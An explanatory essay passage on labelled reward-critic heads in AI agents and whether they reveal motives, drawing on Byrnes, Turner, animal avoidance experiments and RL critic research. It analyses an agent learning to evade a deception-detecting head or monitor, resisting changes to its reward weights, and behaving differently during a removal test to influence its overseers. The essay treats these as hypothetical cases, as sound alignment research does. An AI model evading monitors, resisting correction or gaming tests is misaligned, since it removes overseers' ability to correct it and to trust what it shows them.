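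Suppose a head has learned to recognise thoughts about deceiving people, and the reward function takes away 10 points whenever that head responds. The agent then loses 10 points as soon as it considers a lie, even one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovery. Byrnes thinks human compassion works similarly. He imagines an all-powerful being who offers to buy his spouse a small bubble tea if he agrees to the destruction of a distant planet full of happy aliens. He would refuse even if nobody could find out, because the thought of the aliens suffering is itself unpleasant.

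*Reward Function Design* explains the mechanism using a spider. The genome can build a detector for a spider that someone can see, but not for one they merely know is nearby. If the detector alone controlled the reward, the critic would learn that closing your eyes solves the problem. Byrnes therefore proposes that a learned predictor also feeds into the reward, so that knowing about the spider remains unpleasant. For compassion, he thinks the predictor learns only when other people are physically present but still responds when they are absent, so most people don't gradually learn to mistreat absent friends. This is a selective pause of the kind discussed above. Innate detectors of faces and voices control when it happens, but programmers have no comparably simple detector for deception.

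These rewards give the agent a reason to avoid triggering the heads. If the deception head responds to the thought "I'll lie to her", the agent might learn to think "I'll keep this simple for her" and reach the same result without the penalty. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes something similar in people, who may shut out another person's suffering because doing so feels better than empathising. Experiments have also shown that training a language model against a monitor can teach it to evade the monitor.

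Prediction errors are also a weaker check on a head whose output helps determine the reward, because a wrong output can partly make itself true, as with the expectations of pain in the previous section. Byrnes accepts that the distinction between inner and outer alignment sometimes breaks down for rewards of this kind.

A reader objected that Byrnes's argument against behaviorist rewards seems to apply here too, because an AI could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed. Curiosity also depends on what an agent is thinking, and he believes that rewarding it makes an AI more dangerous. He had already admitted in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that he had not shown exactly how the argument fails for rewards that depend on thoughts.

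Byrnes's 2026 notes leave the question open, presenting it as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A far more capable AI might find the idea of getting caught absurd, and then nothing would stop it from lying. The optimist replies that people also take pride in their virtues and may care how they would look to Jesus, or even to a cartoon character who can't catch them. The pessimist answers that pride needs occasional contact with people who might really disapprove, and that people with unchecked power often behave badly.

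The same difficulty affects the deception head. If it keeps learning from what people notice, it may learn that undetected lies are harmless, but if it stops learning, it may fail to recognise new kinds of deception. Programmers could train a second deception head and use it only for monitoring, not for reward, so that the agent would gain nothing by fooling it. But if both heads learned from the same examples, they would probably make similar mistakes, and the second would often miss the same deceptive thoughts as the first.

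## Whether behaviour follows the labelled values

A head can predict its signal perfectly, even in new situations, and still explain nothing about what the agent does, because the policy is separate from the critic and may not use its values. Some agents choose every action using the critic's values, while others stop using the critic when training ends and would behave exactly the same if it were deleted.

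### Three ways to connect a critic to behaviour

Suppose an agent at a dinner party thinks of telling a joke. Its approval head outputs 3 for the idea and its effort head outputs −1, for a total of 2. Keeping quiet totals 0. The agent tells the joke. How much the approval head's output explains this choice depends on how the agent made it.

The agent may have used the critic to choose, scoring both options and taking the one with the higher total, as in most of the examples so far. In that case the heads explain the choice completely, because without approval the joke would score −1 and the agent would keep quiet.

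Or the critic may have mattered only during training. Its prediction errors made joke-telling more likely then, and the policy now chooses actions without using the critic's output. The output of 3 may still correctly forecast how the guests will react, but the agent would tell the joke without it, so the output is at most a clue to why the habit formed.

The critic may also have a veto. The policy proposes one idea at a time, and the agent acts on an idea if its total is positive. The heads' values then explain why the joke passed, but not why the agent thought of a joke. Complimenting the host might have scored 5, but the critic would never have scored it if the policy never proposed it. The threshold is also easy to pass. If the host rewards jokes with cake worth 4, the total rises to 6, and the joke would pass even without the approval head.

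| Role of the critic | What the approval head explains | Effect of removing the approval head (no cake) |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses | Why the joke beat the other options | The agent stops telling jokes at once |
| Trained the policy | At most, why the habit formed | None |
| Vetoes | Why the agent didn't drop the idea | Jokes still come up, but the agent drops them |

Many agents combine these roles. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* points out that Go programs like AlphaGo use both a search that directly maximizes reward and a set of learned shortcuts that guide the search. The program learns these shortcuts by imitating the search's results. A move that once took many calls to the critic to find may therefore become the first one the policy proposes, and the critic can have less influence on decisions as the program improves.

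### Habits and the veto

In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, Byrnes accepts that the policy will lag behind a change in the critic, because the policy learns only from the total. A person who lost the desire for respect overnight would still think of making jokes, and might sometimes make one out of habit. But once they considered the idea, they would find it unappealing and drop it.

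Byrnes thinks this is probably enough for safety. In his view, an advanced AI is only really dangerous when it comes up with clever ideas that its programmers didn't think of, and he considers it almost certain that such planning would use the value function, at least in a brain-like AI. Unchecked habits would then be mostly harmless, and the heads would cover the dangerous plans.

The argument is sound for a plan that is new from start to finish, since an agent can't have a habit of doing something it has never thought of. In Byrnes's model of the brain, the brain would also drop the plan if the thought of it had negative valence. But an old habit can become dangerous when circumstances change. For example, an AI may have copied its work to the same backup server for years. Its company then moves it to a secret project without noticing that an outside contractor now runs the server. The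 next backup leaks the project, although the AI had no new idea and made no plan.

New plans also consist largely of familiar steps. An agent might like the idea of finishing a report by Friday, then carry out hundreds of small steps without considering most of them. An observer who read the heads when the agent adopted the plan would learn why it wanted to finish the report, but little about a step it took automatically on Wednesday.

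A policy can be inventive without a critic. A language model, for example, can write a plan nobody has written before, one token at a time, without needing a value function to evaluate it. So Byrnes's claim, which he restricts to brain-like AI, doesn't carry over to language models in general.

Even when a critic evaluates an action, the agent may not follow that evaluation. *Distinct cortico-striatal compartments drive competition between adaptive and automatized behavior* (2023) describes a simulation of brain circuits in which the reward for a practised action loses its value. The part of the model that represents the prefrontal cortex learns this quickly, but strong connections elsewhere keep producing the old action for a while. The simulation shows that an agent can have an up-to-date value for an action and still act against it, though it doesn't show how often this happens in real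 brains.

Byrnes's claim is therefore plausible for deliberate planning in the kind of AI he has in mind, but it leaves out a lot of behaviour that could be harmful.

### What reward leaves behind

Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay that reward mainly strengthens whatever thinking led to it, and that a trained agent usually ends up caring about the things it was thinking about at the time. He thinks people are wrong to assume that such an agent is trying to get reward.

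Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens the patterns that the robot's network has been processing, which involve rubbish, bins and arm movements. Later, the robot learns that the button causes the rewards. Turner asks why it would seize the button. Past rewards haven't strengthened thoughts about the button, and a robot that cares about clearing up rubbish could foresee that pressing the button all day would leave the rubbish on the floor.

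He also rejects the argument that, because training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it must produce reward-seekers. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their goal. Training that selects for reward selects equally for everything that reliably comes with it. If a robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours robots that get reward, robots that reach goals and robots that approach red things.

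On this view, a labelled head describes the wrong part of the agent. A critic head for the button would correctly output a high value as the robot approached some rubbish, but the robot's motive would be in its policy and would concern rubbish. The label would name the signal that shaped the motive, much as it does on the modest reading defended earlier. The large difference is that if the policy acts alone, the motive no longer depends on the head, so the robot would keep clearing up rubbish after programmers removed the head.

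Turner wrote about algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without planning. For other agents, he suspects the important factor is how much of their computation goes into searching for good actions as they act. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible future, would maximize reward. In 2025 he added that he had overlooked that language models read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about it that training could strengthen.

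Byrnes agrees with much of this. He doesn't think a brain-like AI would judge plans by the reward it expects, and he illustrates this with his own indifference to cocaine. But in his model, the Thought Assessors' judgements still help decide whether a thought survives. Turner's argument is therefore a serious objection to reading motives from a critic that only trained the policy, but a much weaker one if the critic still chooses or vetoes thoughts.

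### Avoidance without fear

Psychologists faced a similar puzzle long before anyone built such agents. A rat can learn to avoid a shock by running to another room when a tone sounds, but it was unclear what kept rewarding the rat for running once it no longer got shocked. *Safety out of control* (2016) explains that the absence of a shock is an odd kind of reward, since shocks are absent nearly all the time. The most influential answer was Orval Mowrer's two-factor theory of 1947, which holds that the animal first learns to fear the tone and then learns to run because running relieves the fear.

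If this theory is right, an animal that is no longer afraid should stop running. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) describes one of the first experiments to cast doubt on this, published by Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne in 1953. Dogs learned to jump over a barrier at the sound of a buzzer to avoid a strong shock. The researchers then turned off the shock for good. The dogs kept jumping, even after 200 more trials, though they seemed less and less afraid.

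In 1963, Kamin, Brimer and Black measured rats' fear separately from their avoidance of a shock, because an animal that looks calm might still be afraid. The rats first learned to press a lever for food. In a different box, they then learned to avoid a shock when they heard a signal, and training stopped when a rat had avoided the shock 1, 3, 9 or 27 times in a row. The researchers then played the signal while the rats were pressing the lever for food, since frightened rats press less. The rats that had avoided 27 shocks in a row were less afraid of the signal than those that had avoided 9, although they had become more reliable at avoiding the shock.

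It is tempting to conclude that fear had stopped driving the behaviour and a habit had taken over. An agent with an actor and a critic shows how this could happen, as Tiago Maia argued in 2010. Suppose the buzzer has a value of −8 because shocks used to follow it, and the other side of the barrier has a value of 0. The first jump produces a prediction error of

0 + 0.9 × 0 − (−8) = +8

so the policy becomes more likely to jump. The critic also learns that the buzzer no longer leads to shocks, because the dog keeps jumping in time, and the buzzer's value rises towards 0. The error shrinks with it. Once the error is 0, jumping brings no more relief, but nothing discourages it either, so the policy stays as it is. An observer who looked at the pain head would see an output near 0 and an agent that jumps every time.

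A habit of this kind should fade eventually if jumping takes effort. When the dog happens to stay put, it saves a little energy, and its policy shifts slightly towards staying. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (2018) describes a model that includes this effort, and rodents that behaved similarly. The rodents got faster at avoiding over the first 20 trials, even though the researchers had already turned off the shocks. After 270 trials, they waited past the time when the shock used to come.

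But a dog that shows little fear may still be jumping to avoid pain. Suppose its pain head can score actions, and outputs 0 for jumping and −10 for staying. A dog that is sure it will jump expects no pain and has no reason to be afraid, yet its choice depends entirely on the difference between those two scores. Neither the dog's fear nor a critic that scores only the present situation would reveal that difference. The experiments can't distinguish this dog from one that jumps purely out of habit, because nobody can observe its estimate for staying.

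This explanation also predicts that some fear should remain if avoidance sometimes fails. Franke, Melzig and Benke (2024), in *Persistent defensive reactivity during extensive avoidance training as a potential mechanism*, tested 24 people in roughly these conditions. Two coloured shapes warned of an electric shock to one arm or the other, and a third was safe. People could press a button to cancel the shock, but this worked 80% of the time. Each shape appeared 30 times and stayed on the screen after the press. The researchers measured sweating and how strongly people blinked at sudden bursts of noise. Signs of fear persisted after people pressed the button, even late in training, which is reasonable given that they still had a one in five chance of a shock.

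Others think the warning comes to mean safety. In *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* (2013), Oleson and Cheer report training rats to press a lever within two seconds of a warning light, which prevented a shock and started a tone that marked 20 safe seconds. When the light came on, a rat's dopamine rose if it was about to press in time and fell if it was about to fail. They think the light first predicts a shock and later becomes the earliest sign of safety, so the animal is working towards something good. *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance* (2014) also found that a signal marking a safe period reinforces avoidance in rats.

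A labelled critic could produce this pattern without any reward for safety. The rats in Oleson and Cheer's experiment avoided about half of the shocks, so if a shock counts as −10, the light alone has a value of about −5. A rat that is about to press can expect 0, which is an improvement of 5. The dopamine rise could therefore reflect this improvement in the pain head's prediction.

Finally, fear may have persisted without being detected. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, for a textbook on learning, gives the reply that fear is best understood as a central state or an expectation, not an outward reaction. If so, a calm dog may still expect a shock if it stays. The reply is reasonable, but it makes two-factor theory harder to test, because almost any calm animal could be afraid in this sense.

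These explanations may all be right at different stages. *Measuring maladaptive avoidance* (2022) notes that animals mostly freeze in fear early in avoidance training, and that the learned response takes over gradually. With labelled critics, the pain head should be read for each option separately, because the agent may still be acting because of pain when the head predicts no pain in its present situation.

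### Critics in games, robots and language models

Unlike psychologists, AI researchers can look inside the agents they study, and they have found that a policy can work well even when its critic is poor. Most of this evidence is about critics with a single output, and much of it predates 2025.

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents often ignored it and ran to the far right anyway. The training algorithm, PPO, uses the critic to train the policy but not to choose actions, so an agent running past the coin would have kept running whatever a critic head labelled "coin" had predicted.

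The policy and the critic could also learn different things from the same levels, since training corrects them for different errors. A critic might associate reward with the wall at the end of the level, while the policy learned only to move right. An observer who read the critic would then be wrong about the agent's goal, and would discover the mistake only in a level where moving right did not lead to the wall.

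In 2018 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues examined the critics in PPO and similar algorithms, mostly on simulated robots. The critics matched their training targets well but estimated the true values poorly. They still reduced the noise in the policy's training, but by far less than the true values would have.

A policy can learn despite an inaccurate critic because PPO uses the critic mainly as a baseline. Suppose the critic predicts a score of 0.2 when it should predict 0.6. PPO updates the policy using the score minus the prediction. A successful attempt, which scores 1, therefore gives 0.8 instead of 0.4, and a failed attempt, which scores 0, gives −0.2 instead of −0.6. Both values are too high, but the gap between them is still 1, so over many attempts the policy learns to prefer whatever leads to success. (In practice PPO also mixes in some of the critic's later estimates, so a bad critic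 can bias the policy.) Good behaviour is thus little evidence that the critic is accurate, let alone that its heads describe the agent's motives.

Critics for language models had similar trouble. In 2024 Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues studied models that were learning to solve maths problems. The critics' estimates of the chance that a half-finished solution would succeed were often wrong, and their rankings of possible next steps were little better than random. The researchers' method, VinePPO, replaces the critic with repeated attempts from the same point. If six of nine attempts reach the right answer, the value of that point is 6/9, or 0.67.

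Many developers have since dropped the critic. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 and used it to train its R1 reasoning model, released in January 2025. In GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and the average score is the baseline. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, so training encourages the two correct answers and discourages the others. This saves the memory and computation that a critic would need, and GRPO and its variants quickly became a standard choice for open reasoning models.

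Critics are still in use, however. In April 2025 researchers at ByteDance described VAPO, a training method that starts from a more carefully trained critic. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 60 on a set of competition maths problems after training with VAPO, while the same base model scored 50 after training with DAPO, ByteDance's method without a critic. The method of Tan and colleagues, with its separate heads, also uses a critic. Critics can evidently be improved, but accuracy alone doesn't connect them to behaviour, because in both systems the critic helps train the policy and the finished model can write its answers without it.

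An observer could use VinePPO's method to get labelled forecasts for a model without a critic. They would have the model finish an answer nine times from the same point and score each version separately for harm, helpfulness and so on. This would take much more computation than reading a head, and it would show what the model is likely to do but not what motivates it.

### The removal test

To test whether a head explains a behaviour, programmers can remove the head from the total and see if the behaviour stops. This shows the effect directly, whereas the influence measure described earlier estimates it from a small step.

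Changing a head's weight gradually makes the test more precise. Take the agent with one plan worth 1 for food and 6 for approval, and another worth 4 for food and 2 for approval. If w is the weight of approval, the plans are equally good when

1 + 6w = 4 + 2w

which gives w = 0.75. If the heads really decide, the agent should pick the first plan whenever the weight is above 0.75 and the second whenever it is below. If it doesn't switch until the weight falls to 0.3, something other than the heads' totals must be favouring the first plan, and habit is an obvious suspect. If it never switches, the approval head may have nothing to do with the choice.

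The programmers should write down their prediction before the test and stop all learning while it runs. Otherwise the policy may adapt to the new weights, and they could mistake a habit that faded over a week for a motive that responded immediately. They should also remove a head that ought to make no difference, such as the comfort head that gave both plans 50, to check that removing a head doesn't itself disrupt the agent's behaviour. And they should record what the policy proposes as well as what the agent does. If the agent keeps proposing jokes and dropping them, its veto is working. Afterwards, they can switch learning back on and time how long the proposals take to fade.

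If removing a head doesn't change the behaviour, that head's signal could still be a motive for it. The agent would still tell the joke that earned both approval and cake if only one of those two heads were removed, so programmers may have to remove heads in pairs. If the policy takes the heads' outputs as input, they should leave those outputs alone and change only the heads' weights in the total, because a sudden zero in the input could disrupt the policy for reasons unrelated to motivation.

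MacGlashan and colleagues came close to this test when they reduced the weight of their robot's penalty for falling. But they did so during training, to help the robot learn, so we can't tell from the result whether the robot's choices changed immediately or only as it learned a new policy.

Psychologists have used an animal version of this test for decades. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Before the test, they spent 45 minutes drinking either that flavour or a different one. During the test the lever gave nothing, so the mice couldn't learn anything new about its rewards. Mice with little training pressed less after drinking the lever's flavour than after drinking the other one. Their pressing depended on the drink's current value, as did the behaviour of the rats that approached the salt lever as soon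 as they lacked salt.

Results in people vary more. In *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion* (2025), people learned online to avoid unpleasant sounds and practised far longer than they needed to. Nearly half kept responding to cues after the outcome had lost its importance. These people tended to report an urge to respond and difficulty suppressing it. Poorer learning or failure to notice the change did not explain their responding. *Threat reversal learning and avoidance habits in generalised anxiety disorder* (2022) found that most people stopped responding. Five healthy people and nine patients with anxiety continued, a difference that could easily be chance.

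A response that persists isn't always a practised habit, either. Krypotos and colleagues taught people that one shape meant a shock and another meant safety, then removed the electrodes. People were still quicker to avoid the first shape and approach the second than to do the reverse, although they had never been able to learn that avoiding the first shape helped. In an AI, a fixed rule that responds directly to a prediction could have a similar effect, and changing the weights in the total would not change that rule.

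The results from people and mice suggest that testing an agent once is not enough. It might pass early in training, when it still compares options, and fail a year later, when the same behaviour has become automatic.

### Real-time steering

If a head passes the removal test, programmers can use it to control the agent as well as to understand it. Byrnes calls changing the weights while the agent runs "real-time steering". He expects it to change a brain-like AI's long-term plans and deepest desires immediately, and compares this to how being tired, sad or angry can make a person's most important goals temporarily lose their appeal.

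If programmers set the weight of approval to zero, the policy would still lag behind the change. For example, if 60% of the ideas it proposes at a party are still jokes, and the agent rejects every joke and accepts anything else, it will consider an average of 1/0.4, or 2.5, ideas before it acts. This wastes time but isn't dangerous, and the policy learns to propose fewer jokes as the agent keeps finding them unappealing. The real risk is in habits that the critic never evaluates, because the new weights don't affect them until the policy has learned from new experience.

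Byrnes thinks the feature is worth having but is unsure how to use it. He points out that a driver can see the road, while people may have only a vague idea of what an AI is trying to do. He has since said that he has no good plan for using the feature to make an AI safe and could arguably have left it out. Steering also assumes that the programmers know which weight to change, which involves all the same difficulties as interpreting a label.

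The agent may also object to being steered. As noted in the previous section, an AI with preferences about the future would normally want control of its own rewards. The two plans from the removal test show why this extends to the weights. At the current weights, the first plan is worth 7 and the second 6. The agent can foresee that if programmers halve the weight of approval, it will choose the second plan. It judges that prospect by its current weights, so it would count the change as a loss of 1. If blocking the change took an effort of 0.3, the agent would end up with 6.7 instead of 6, so it would prefer to block it even if it had no drive to protect itself.

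The agent wouldn't resist every change to its weights. The reader who raised this objection with Byrnes noted that an AI would welcome a change that made it better at achieving what it already wants. The agent would also have to resist before the change, because afterwards it judges everything by the new weights and has no reason to restore the old ones. Steering should therefore be easiest with an agent that doesn't yet understand that people can change its weights.

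The same is true of the removal test. An agent that understood the test might stop telling jokes during it if that made the programmers more likely to restore approval's old weight. The results are easiest to trust early in training, before the agent can anticipate the test, but its habits have not had time to form by then.
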